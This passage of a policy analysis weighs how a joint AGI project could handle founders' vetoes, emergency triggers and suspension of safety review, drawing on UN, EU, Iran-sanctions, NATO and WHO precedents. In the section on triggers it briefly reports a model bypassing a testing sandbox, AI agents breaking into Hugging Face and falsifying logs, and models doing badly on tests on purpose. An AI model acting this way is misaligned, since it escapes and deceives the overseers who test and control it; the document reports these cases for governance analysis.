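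Under the resolution, if a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force against an aggressor. At the time, any seven of the Council's eleven members could call the meeting, and because this was a procedural vote, nobody could veto it. The Soviet Union objected that the resolution violated the UN Charter, which gives the Council primary responsibility for peace.

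The United States and its allies had an easy majority in the Assembly in 1950, but in 1956 Uniting for Peace was used against two of those allies. Britain and France had attacked Egypt and vetoed Council resolutions against the attack. The Council moved the matter to the Assembly by seven votes to two. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and both countries withdrew. In the same week, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly met on that too, but Soviet troops stayed. Although the Assembly had no more power over Britain than over the Soviet Union, Britain depended on financial support that the United States was withholding.

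The Soviet Union refused to pay for the Suez force and for a later one in the Congo. By 1964 it owed so much that, under the Charter, it could lose its Assembly vote. To avoid a confrontation over this, the Assembly went through almost an entire session without formal votes. The United States also lost its dependable majority in the Assembly as former colonies joined the UN.

A joint project could let a full assembly of members, with one vote each, take over a decision that four founders had blocked. If the assembly could only make recommendations, its support might embarrass the founders, but the model's weights would stay encrypted. If it could give binding orders, the other members could override the founders' veto whenever they disagreed with it. The United States should also be wary of giving the assembly binding power, because an assembly that could override US allies could later override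 the United States.

### Choosing another legal basis: the frozen Russian assets

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets in Europe, worth about €210 billion. Under the EU's sanctions rules, all 27 governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money by refusing once to renew it. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) describes how the Council, where the governments vote, removed this risk on 12 December 2025. It used a treaty article meant for economic crises, which requires only a qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population). The Council adopted the measure nine days after the European Commission proposed it.

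To use an economic article, the governments had to present the freeze as economic policy. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) argues that any money returned to Russia would probably help pay for sabotage and other hostile acts, which would damage the EU's economy. The governments also replaced a freeze that lapsed unless everyone renewed it with one that continues until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction and no longer seriously endangers the EU's economy. Even then, a qualified majority has to vote to wind it down. The measures are officially temporary and the Commission must review them every year, but they could easily remain in force after everyone who voted for them has left office.

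Ukraine's supporters gained security against a single veto. They also gained bargaining power because, as Fortune (2025) reports, nobody could now use the assets in a peace deal without European approval. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the step unlawful. Belgium, where most of the assets are, voted for the regulation but reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in a statement that it should not set a precedent. They had reason to worry, because the Council adopted five regulations under Article 122 between 2010 and 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023 alone, according to Kreilinger. Some of that increase came from the war's effect on energy supplies, not just from the convenience of the article.

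Kreilinger thought the most immediate danger was that Hungary would retaliate by vetoing anything that still needed unanimity. Hungary did hold up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for several months (Jones, 2026, *EU unblocks €90 billion loan to Ukraine*). But *Oil for a loan* (Matuszak) attributes the end of that veto directly to Ukraine's decision to resume carrying Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia through a pipeline, so the veto looks more like bargaining over oil than retaliation for December. Either way, the EU had bypassed only one of Hungary's vetoes, and Hungary could use the others to get what it wanted.

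The legal consequences are still uncertain. Hungary has asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation (Austrian Parliament, *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26*, 2026). Russia's central bank has also sued, objecting that the ban on transfers has no end date and denies it judicial protection (JURIST, *Bank of Russia challenges European Commission over frozen assets*). *From Security to Economics* (2025), by legal scholars on Verfassungsblog, argues that the freeze is really foreign policy and that the Council exceeded its powers. The assets also help to secure the €90 billion loan, and the paper warns that lenders might be unable to enforce that security.

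The change of legal basis may also have given the freeze's opponents a better chance in court. In September 2026 the General Court of the European Union dismissed a separate Hungarian complaint about spending the assets' revenue on Ukraine's forces (*Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24*, 2026). The judges held that they had no jurisdiction over decisions directly tied to political or strategic choices in foreign policy. Governments that call a measure economic will find it harder to use that defence. Világgazdaság's *Kiderült* (2026) reports that Hungary's new government withdrew two other suits over such spending in November, but not the suit against the freeze.

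Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States could try the same method without amending the treaty. Deployment is a major decision, but the United States could present it as an ordinary one, which it can approve alone. After the disputed warning, it could run the untested model on the members' government networks and call this a security upgrade. The treaty should therefore define deployment by what the model can reach and do. It could also treat a decision as major whenever, say, three founders claim that it is. They would sometimes abuse that right to cause delay, but a court ruling two years later would come too late if the model had already caused a disaster.

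### Turning the veto round: the Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran ended UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The negotiators solved this by agreeing that, after a complaint that Iran had broken the agreement, the Security Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

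Any country taking part in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions automatically returned, or "snapped back". A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and no other member could veto their return.

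Britain, France and Germany sent this notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four, and sanctions returned on 28 September. Everyone knew that Britain, France or the United States could veto a resolution, but none of them needed to.

The three European governments got the sanctions restored three weeks before the snapback power was due to expire. Iran, Russia and China objected that the Europeans had not kept their side of the agreement and had no right to use the power. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so governments no longer agreed on whether the sanctions were in force. Iran had agreed on 9 September to terms for resuming nuclear inspections but later declared that arrangement over. Inspectors had already lost access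 to important sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June, so the snapback was only one reason for the loss of oversight.

In 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, the United States tried to trigger the snapback. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said that it no longer had the right, and the sanctions stayed off. If a single member can trigger an automatic process, the treaty has to specify which members qualify and whether they lose the right by breaking the rules themselves.

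A snapback would suit the benefits that a joint project gives to non-members in good standing. Any founder could complain that a country was training a forbidden model, and that country would lose its profits and access after 30 days unless the members voted to continue them. If continuing them required two thirds of the votes, the United States could end any country's benefits by filing a complaint, because the other members can't reach two thirds without it. If five of the nine founders were enough, five allies who doubted the accusation could protect a country that the United States had wrongly accused. The choice of majority would decide most cases, so the founders should debate it before any country is under suspicion.

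The same method would be dangerous for safety tests. Suppose the ten weeks of tests ended after two weeks unless six founders voted to extend them. Four founders could then end the tests, whereas under the main Intelsat for AGI proposal it takes four founders to keep them going.

### Postponing the veto: Article III of MIRI's draft

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI lets officials change some rules before governments can veto the change. Article III creates a technical body under a Director-General. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training runs, the number of chips that anyone may connect without monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval. No treaty with this rule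 exists, so there is no record of who would gain or object.

The rule suits a halt on dangerous AI. If someone discovered a cheaper training method, the Director-General could lower the limit that afternoon, and an overcautious choice would delay some researchers by a month. The change lapses after 30 days if the Council is deadlocked, so the people who want to keep it must get the Council to agree.

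But Article III lets the Director-General loosen the rules as well as tighten them, and a month of looser limits could have permanent results. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days, which is a hundred times the draft's limit for a training run. The Council could let the looser limit lapse on day 30, but by then the model would exist, and somebody might have copied it.

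The draft is also unclear about when the veto begins. Another paragraph of Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and mentions no waiting period. If that applies to emergency changes, either government could cancel one on the second day, and the 30 days are only a maximum. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on day 31. The Council can recall a Director-General who abuses the power, but its active decisions need consensus, so one government could presumably block the recall of an official it liked.

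After a disputed breakout warning, a joint project could postpone its founders' vetoes while it tightens security, restricts the rival's access to the project's models or starts up spare chips. The founders could review these steps a few days later and undo most of them. A later veto would not protect against deploying the half-tested model or attacking the rival's data centres.

### Keeping the veto but making members use it: the silence procedure

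NATO takes its decisions by consensus, so every member has a veto. To save time, its secretary general can circulate a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes unless a government objects in writing before then. This is called a silence procedure, and objecting is called breaking silence. Under this procedure, a member can't block a decision by missing a meeting or waiting indefinitely for instructions, and the other members know who objected and can ask why.

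On 6 February 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, NATO Secretary General George Robertson used the silence procedure for plans to defend Turkey against a possible Iraqi attack. The deadline for objections was the morning of 10 February. France and Belgium, with German support, broke silence because they thought military planning would undermine diplomacy. The procedure worked as intended, since the whole alliance knew within four days who was holding up the plans and why.

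In February 2003, NATO could not agree on plans to defend Turkey in case of war with Iraq, because France, Belgium and Germany objected. NATO then moved the decision to its Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left the integrated military command in 1966. Belgium and Germany dropped their objections there on 16 February, and Turkey got surveillance aircraft and missile defences. The move removed France's veto, but only over plans to defend a member. The allies would have had far more trouble moving a decision to attack Iraq.

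In a joint project, the director could circulate a proposal to deploy the model early and give the founders 24 hours to object. This would prevent founders from blocking the proposal by delaying their answer, but it could also change the result without anybody changing their mind. Suppose the United States and three allies support deployment, two allies oppose it, and three others can't get a decision from their governments in a day. If the proposal needs six votes, it would fail an ordinary vote with four but pass with seven if silence counted as consent.

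An ally that had not seen the evidence might also keep quiet for fear of looking disloyal. The response period should therefore start only when every founder's analysts have seen the files behind the warning. For an irreversible action, the treaty could require six written approvals and keep the deadline, so every government would still have to answer.

### What a veto is worth if others can bypass it

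An ally that joined the project because it had a veto could reasonably complain that the veto is worth very little if it fails in a crisis, when the ally would most need it. Suppose the ally expects 20 major decisions. It would lose 1 point from a bad choice in each of 19 decisions, and 50 points from a bad choice in the other, a crisis. A veto that blocked every bad choice would prevent a loss of 69 points. If the other members can bypass the veto in the crisis, it would prevent a loss of only 19 points, or about 28% of its original value.

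The ally loses much less if the bypass covers only measures that members can undo. If those account for 10 of the 50 crisis points, the ally keeps 59 of its 69 points, or 86%. An ally might accept this in exchange for a faster response to real threats. A treaty that bypassed the veto on everything would have to offer the ally something else, such as money or a larger share of the chips, and the ally would be right to ask how long it would keep receiving them.

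A member that expects to lose its veto may stop taking part. In mid-1965, France withdrew its representatives from the Council of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, for about seven months, partly because majority voting would soon apply to more decisions. It returned in January 1966 after the members agreed to keep talking when a country's very important interests were at stake, which in practice preserved the veto for years. But Hungary stayed in the EU after other members got round its veto in December 2025, and the Soviet Union stayed in the UN after Uniting for Peace. Both still had other vetoes and a good deal to lose by leaving.

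The usual objection to a veto that nobody can bypass is that it will drive out the strongest member and leave its allies' vetoes worthless. American senators' anger at the Quebec Agreement supports this, but the United States has stayed in the Security Council for more than 80 years even though four other governments can block its resolutions. It can tolerate their vetoes partly because it can still act outside the Council, as it did in Iraq. A divided encryption key would be harder to tolerate, because it would stop the United States from using the model at all.

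The earlier figures, a gain of 25 points from speeding up in a real breakout and a loss of 5 in a false alarm, allow a rough estimate of how such a veto would affect Washington. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one real breakout during the project's life, and the allies would wrongly block action half the time. The expected loss from the veto is 0.1 × 0.5 × 25 = 1.25 points. If the United States would also act on one false alarm, and the allies would block that half the time, the veto prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. On these numbers, even the United States is better off with the veto. But governments seldom expect their own alarms to be false, so Washington would probably count the loss from the veto and overlook the larger benefit.

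A compromise would be to make the veto impossible to bypass for a fixed term and then renegotiate. Forethought favours explicitly interim arrangements for a coalition that develops AGI, and the original Intelsat also began with interim agreements. When permanent ones replaced them in 1973, the American share of the vote fell below half. The United States might accept a strong allied veto more readily if the veto had an end date. Its allies would have to be sure that this date fell well after the project expected to reach AGI, because otherwise Washington could wait for the veto to expire.

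## Measurable triggers compared with discretionary declarations

A treaty that lets members bypass a veto in an emergency must define how an emergency starts. With a measurable trigger, the founders name a fact in advance, for example that a non-member has trained a model with more than 10^27 operations, and the fast-track clause applies once somebody establishes that fact. With a discretionary declaration, they name a person or body to judge whether a rival is nearing dangerous capability. In a mixed form, nobody can propose suspending a veto until the measured condition holds, and the members must then vote on whether there is an emergency.

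Suppose again that the United States warns the board that a rival will overtake the project within three months. A discretionary clause lets whoever declares the emergency act on the warning alone. With a measurable trigger, the vetoes stay in force until the agreed figure appears, even if the warning is true. The mixed form would stop a member that had an alarming story but no measurement, and it would let a sceptical board refuse if the figure had an innocent explanation. But the project could miss a real breakout, either because it never showed up in the measurement or because it did and the board still wasn't persuaded.

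### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply how it applies to them, which favours rules.

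Writing a rule for a breakout would take a lot of work, because somebody would have to decide in advance which level of capability is dangerous. That work is easiest to justify for a rule that will apply many times, and a project might face only one breakout. This favours a standard such as "dangerously close", but the members would then have to argue about what it means during a crisis, when they have the least time.

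Publishing the rule also reveals the threshold to the rival. A foreign government that knew 10^27 operations would trigger the clause might stay below that limit to avoid an emergency, which could be what the founders want. Or it might build the most dangerous system it could with slightly fewer operations.

A rule also fits some cases badly. A computing threshold would catch a huge but harmless weather model and miss a small model that a rival had trained on the outputs of a better one. The founders could add exceptions and extra conditions and still have a rule, since Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A more detailed trigger would fit better, but it would give members more to argue about.

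Discretion is riskiest when the member using it has information the others lack. A hawkish member with secret intelligence can skew a judgment of how close a rival is to dangerous capability more easily than it can change a public count of chips. But if only that member can do the counting, a measurable trigger gives the other members little protection.

### What a trigger could measure

**Training compute.** Outsiders cannot count the operations in a rival's training run, so an analyst has to estimate how many chips the rival used, how fast they ran and for how long, and multiply. Scher and colleagues note that even among well-known models, only some have reliable figures. A rival could hide a large run by spreading it over several sites, or could need only a smaller run because it had copied a stronger model.

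A limit on operations also becomes too lax as algorithms improve. If developers needed a third as much computing each year for the same result, a run of 10^26 operations in two years would match one of 9 × 10^26 today. That run would produce almost the model that a 10^27 limit was meant to catch, while using only a tenth of the limit. AI companies handle this by measuring "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A rival can calculate effective compute for its own models, but an outsider would need to know the rival's algorithms to do the same.

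**Chip stocks.** Chips are easier to count than operations because few factories make them. Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by combining sales records and compulsory reporting with power readings, informants and inspections. Outside monitored sites, they would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An outside rival wouldn't report its chips or admit inspectors, so the project would have to rely on spying and trade data, which miss smuggled and rented chips. The same limit would allow more capable AI as algorithms improved. The treaty would also have to count performance instead of units, because each new generation of chips does more work.

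Members could manipulate a chip count too. The American government licenses sales of advanced chips to China, so it could push a Chinese rival over the limit by approving an order.

The trigger could be a test score. Anyone can test a released model, and a board would get a result within days. A rival that wanted to avoid the trigger could keep its best model secret or train it to do badly on the test. The model might also interfere with the test on its own. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox (a sealed computer environment) that UK AISI was using to test it.

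Benchmark scores become outdated as triggers faster than any other candidate measure. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of unfamiliar, game-like tasks, all of which people can solve. The best AI score in March 2026 was about 0.5%. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*) and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Negotiators drafting a treaty in March could have set the trigger at 30% because it seemed distant, and an American model would have reached it four months later. A Chinese developer seven months behind would reach it around February 2027, when the score might indicate very little about danger.

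GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test on the same day, when different software managed what it kept in memory. A trigger set at 80% would have been met with one setup but not the other. The treaty would therefore have to specify the software around the model as well as the score, but a rival could still use better software than the testers did.

Triggers based on longer tasks are also limited by what current tests can measure. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If the founders had set their trigger at a 40-hour working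 week, these measurements could not have reliably shown whether a model had met it.

A trigger based on the automation of AI research is closest to what members fear, an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratory. It would also stay relevant as algorithms and tests changed, but it is the hardest of the candidate triggers to observe from outside. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) finds that Chinese developers talk openly about AI that improves itself, and that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This ambition is poor evidence of how much research the company's models do now.

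Good measurements would require someone inside the rival's laboratory. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, covers Dario Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators the same access as employees during training. China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao explains that their binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. A rival using a powerful model only for its own research might fall outside those rules. Chinese guidance lists self-improving AI as a danger and calls for developers to check safety during training, but it gives outside evaluators no right to stay in the laboratory.

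The trigger could be a confirmed incident, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, which leaves evidence that its victims can examine and that doesn't go out of date the way a test score does. The United States and China have already had to think about what would count as an incident, because they want a channel for reporting AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that the trigger for using the channel might be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo adds that both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be.

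Confirming an incident can be difficult. VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Governments may also disagree about who is responsible. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless.

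The Hugging Face attack also shows that a developer who isn't a rival can set off an incident trigger. OpenAI is American, and a joint project might well hire it. An incident proves that somebody's system is dangerous, but not that a rival is about to overtake the project. The trigger may also come too late, since a rival that kept its model under control would cause no accident before it was ready to use the model.

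Most of these thresholds become outdated so quickly that somebody would have to revise them every few months. Whoever revised them would have much of the discretion that a measurable trigger was supposed to remove, and could set a new limit that the rival had already passed. The treaty could prevent this by delaying each revision for a month and forbidding revisions while an alarm is under discussion.

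### How the World Health Organization declares emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) leaves its emergency declarations to one person's judgment, but governments use a partly measurable test to decide which outbreaks they must report. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours if it judges that an outbreak meets any two of four criteria: it seriously affects health, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

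The WHO's director-general consults a committee of outside experts before deciding whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, but their advice isn't binding. In July 2022 the director-general declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

Critics have accused the WHO of declaring too much and too little. In April 2009 it declared an emergency over a new strain of H1N1 influenza, and in June it raised its separate pandemic alert to the highest level. Several European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at that level. The disease was milder than feared, and in 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained of wasted money and unjustified alarm. The medical journal BMJ reported that some experts who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had been paid by companies that made influenza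 drugs. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret until the pandemic was over, which increased suspicion. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but criticised the secrecy.

Discretion was only partly to blame in 2009. The highest alert level depended on how widely the virus had spread between regions of the world, a condition it had met, and did not require the disease to be severe. A joint project could repeat this mistake with a trigger that measured the size of a rival's training run accurately but ignored what the model could do.

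The WHO was too slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. It learned of the outbreak in Guinea in March, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails in which officials worried that a declaration might anger the affected countries and harm their economies. In 2015 an independent panel called the delay unjustifiable and recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that the WHO could warn governments without declaring a full emergency. More than 11,000 people eventually died, though nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved.

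Amended regulations came into force on 19 September 2025. They let the director-general declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing one, when a disease is spreading widely (or is very likely to), threatens to overwhelm health systems, and could seriously disrupt societies. They did not add the lower level that the Ebola panel wanted. The United States rejected the amendments.

A joint project could copy the WHO by letting a director declare the emergency after consulting experts, and it should tell its members who the experts were and how each voted. But a WHO declaration leads mostly to recommendations that governments can ignore. A director whose declaration suspended vetoes would face much greater pressure, both from a hawkish member pushing for the declaration and from allies opposing it.

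### Two kinds of sensor

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have minutes to decide whether a warning is true. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines shortly after launch, and radars on the ground detect the missiles some minutes later. Sunlight might cause a false alarm from the satellites, but it wouldn't cause one from the radars.

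On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live computer system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

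In the 1979 NORAD false alarm, agreement between the command posts did not confirm an attack, because they all got their picture from the same computer. Members of a joint project could likewise receive matching assessments from three governments, all based on one intercepted memo. The officers in Colorado discovered the mistake by checking the raw evidence. A sceptical ally could do the same only if the treaty gave its analysts access to that evidence.

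On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. He had to judge before ground radars could have detected any missiles, and he later said he had been far from certain. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

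Petrov's case supports keeping human judgment even when a measured condition is met. A rule that treated one satellite alarm as sufficient would have sent a false attack warning to the Soviet leadership. But a less sceptical officer might have sent it too, so the case is weak support for leaving the decision to one person.

### Requiring two indicators

With the earlier numbers (a real breakout in 5% of alarm periods, 80% detection and 20% false alarms), a single warning is real only about 17% of the time. Now suppose that the clause requires two indicators of this quality, and that they make their mistakes independently. Both detect a real breakout 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both give a false alarm 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The chance that a joint warning is real is then

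(0.05 × 0.64) / (0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.032 / 0.070 = 0.457.

Requiring two indicators also makes the board miss more real breakouts. Of the 50 real breakouts in 1,000 alarm periods, a single indicator misses 10 and the two-indicator rule misses 18. Whether the two-indicator rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On the scale used in the break-even calculation, if the added accident risk is 5%, speeding up in a real breakout gains 25 points and speeding up in a false alarm loses 5. If the added risk is 15%, the gain and the loss are both 15.

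| Rule for declaring | Real breakouts caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Chance that a warning is real | Net points with 5% accident risk | Net points with 15% accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40 | 190 | 17% | +50 | −2,250 |
| Either of two | 48 | 342 | 12% | −510 | −4,410 |
| Both of two | 32 | 38 | 46% | +610 | −90 |
| All of three | 25.6 | 7.6 | 77% | +602 | +270 |

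At the lower accident risk, requiring two indicators is about 12 times as valuable as requiring one, and requiring a third adds no further value. At the higher risk, only the three-indicator rule is better than having no clause. The founders therefore need at least a rough idea of how dangerous hurrying would be before they can decide how much evidence to require.

Letting either of two indicators trigger the clause is worse than relying on one because it produces 342 false alarms. Hawkish members might still prefer that rule because it misses only two real breakouts.

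Waiting for the second indicator also takes time. If the delay cut the chance that speeding up works from 50% to 40%, speeding up in a real breakout would be worth 19 points instead of 25, and the two-indicator rule would still gain 418 points. Acting on one indicator would be just as good only if the chance fell to about 21%. A delay of a week or two is therefore probably worth accepting, unless the rival is only days away.

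All this depends on the indicators being independent. Suppose the second sometimes repeats the first because both rely on the same informant or satellite image. At other times it's independent, as before.

| How often the second indicator repeats the first | Chance that a joint warning is real |
|---|---|
| Never | 46% |
| One time in ten | 38% |
| One time in four | 31% |
| Half the time | 24% |
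| Always | 17% |

If the two indicators share a source one time in ten, the second loses more than a quarter of the gain it would provide if they were independent. If they always share a source, a board that believed they were independent would still put the chance that the rival is near dangerous capability at 46%. If hurrying carried a 5% accident risk, the board would accept that risk on evidence barely above the break-even point.

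Two indicators can share a source of error that is hard to spot. A satellite photograph of a data centre and a reading of its electricity use look like different kinds of evidence, but both could cause a false alarm if the site only serves customers. Two public tests may both overstate the ability of a model trained on similar questions. A better pair might combine evidence of computing with a report from inside the laboratory, provided that the informant's account did not guide the people looking at the photographs. The treaty should also require different members to control the two indicators, so that no single member could manufacture an alarm by supplying both.

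### Graded levels instead of one red line

Each of these rules has a single point at which the emergency begins. Liu Chong doubts that a single threshold suits AI. He heads a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean-language news report by 최 of 30 September 2026, Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, so governments should adjust the strength of their response as the risk changes.

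Liu wants the United States and China to begin by agreeing on how much independence makes an AI dangerous, what behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should make developers slow or stop training. They wouldn't have to share technology or adopt the same industrial policy. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks. That would suit China, so the question of who has to disclose what deserves careful scrutiny, but the case for graded levels doesn't depend on that proposal. The two governments still have no common scale. After meeting Xi in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs finds little further detail in China's record of the meeting.

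Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for a project's own models. Staff would have to report a capability well before it reached the level that required a pause. She warns that companies have often failed to define such levels. When she wrote in 2025, Anthropic expected to reach its next safety level within two years but had not specified which capabilities would put a model at that level. Only xAI had named the tests it would use, but it had not decided which scores would require action.

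For an outside rival, a warning from one indicator could require the project to tighten security, show the evidence to every founder's analysts and look for confirmation. Warnings from two independent indicators could allow the board to vote within days on suspending vetoes. With the earlier numbers, at least one indicator would give a warning in 390 of 1,000 alarm periods, and both would in 70 of those. The project would often reach the one-indicator level, so the measures at that level must be easy to repeat. Members would also get practice handling alarms before they had to make an irreversible decision.

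Levels could make it easier to drift into an emergency. A hawkish member that couldn't persuade the board to suspend vetoes in one step might persuade it to take several smaller steps, each making the next seem natural. Requiring new evidence for every step would reduce this danger. A report used to reach the lower level could then count as only one of the two indicators for the upper level.

A graded system also works badly if a rival skips levels. China's safety framework has warned since 2025 that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times. The board would then need to be able to go straight to the upper level, but it should still require two independent indicators. A member's claim that there was no time to pass through the lower level may be true, but a member could also make that claim to support a fabricated alarm.

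## Whether safety review should ever be suspended

Even a well-designed trigger shows only that a rival may be close. The members must then decide which of the project's own checks they can suspend. They will probably consider safety review first, because it takes weeks. Safety review consists of the tests and approvals a model must pass before the project trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. After the disputed three-month warning, the American representative wants to drop ten weeks of tests on the new model.

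### Skipping, shortening and lowering

People say a review is "suspended" in three different cases, and the risks differ. A board can skip the review and deploy the model without the tests. It can shorten the review by running fewer tests, or allowing less time for them, while still waiting for the results. Or it can lower the standard by running every test and then accepting a result that it would normally reject.

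Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new model has a flaw that could cause a catastrophe. Ten weeks of tests would catch such a flaw 80% of the time, and four weeks would catch it 50% of the time. A board that lowered the standard would run all the tests but accept half of the flaws they found.

| What the board does | Weeks of testing | Chance of deploying a model with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
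| Keeps the full review and the usual standard | 10 | 2% |
| Shortens the review | 4 | 5% |
| Lowers the standard | 10 | 6% |
| Skips the review | 0 | 10% |

Lowering the standard saves only the time that repairs would have taken, so it does little for a board that can't wait ten weeks. But the members would know which flaw they had accepted, and could keep the model away from anything it might damage. Shortening the review is the easiest option to abuse, because somebody could run two days of tests and call that a short review.

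A review can also get weaker without a vote to change it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A joint project that cut its testing staff would shorten every later review.

### The case for exempting review from the clause

If the project's model had a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw before the alarm about the rival, it has at least that chance afterward. Haste may increase the chance, since rushed engineers make more mistakes and have less time to find them. If it rose to 15%, full tests that catch 80% of such flaws would remove 12 percentage points of risk instead of 8, which is 50% more risk removed at the time the board is most tempted to drop the tests.

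An exemption would also reduce both the incentive to raise false alarms and the harm they cause. If no declaration could lead to an untested deployment, a member that wanted to escape the tests would gain nothing by inventing a threat. After an honest false alarm, the project would have hurried for no reason, but it would still have tested its model.

### When waiting could raise total risk

The best argument against exempting safety review from the suspension is that the rival's system may be more dangerous than the project's. Suppose the rival's system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The project's model has a 50% chance of preventing it if deployed at once, 40% if deployed after four weeks, and 20% after ten. Suppose also that any flaw the tests miss causes another catastrophe.

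| What the board does | Total risk if the rival is certainly near | Total risk if there is a 17.4% chance that it is |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the review | 23.5% | 12.3% |
| Shortens it to four weeks | 22.1% | 8.0% |
| Keeps all ten weeks | 25.5% | 6.1% |
| Never deploys the model | 30.0% | 5.2% |

If the rival is certainly near, the full ten-week review raises total risk by 3.4 percentage points compared with the short review, so a treaty that forbade any change to the tests would be hard to defend. But the short review is safer only if the board puts the chance of a near rival above about 47%, and two independent warnings in the earlier example would justify an estimate slightly below that. After a single warning, which has a 17.4% chance of being true, the full review is safer than the short one, and leaving the model switched off is safer still.

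Skipping the tests is never the best choice in the table. It could be if the rival were only days away, because a model delayed by even four weeks would be useless. The board would then have to deploy an untested model or do without it, and deploying would carry less risk if the board was at least 61% sure of the danger. Exempting safety review from suspension would prevent the board from skipping the tests even in that case. Supporters of an exemption have to argue that a board will almost never be that sure of something so precise, and that many boards will wrongly think they are.

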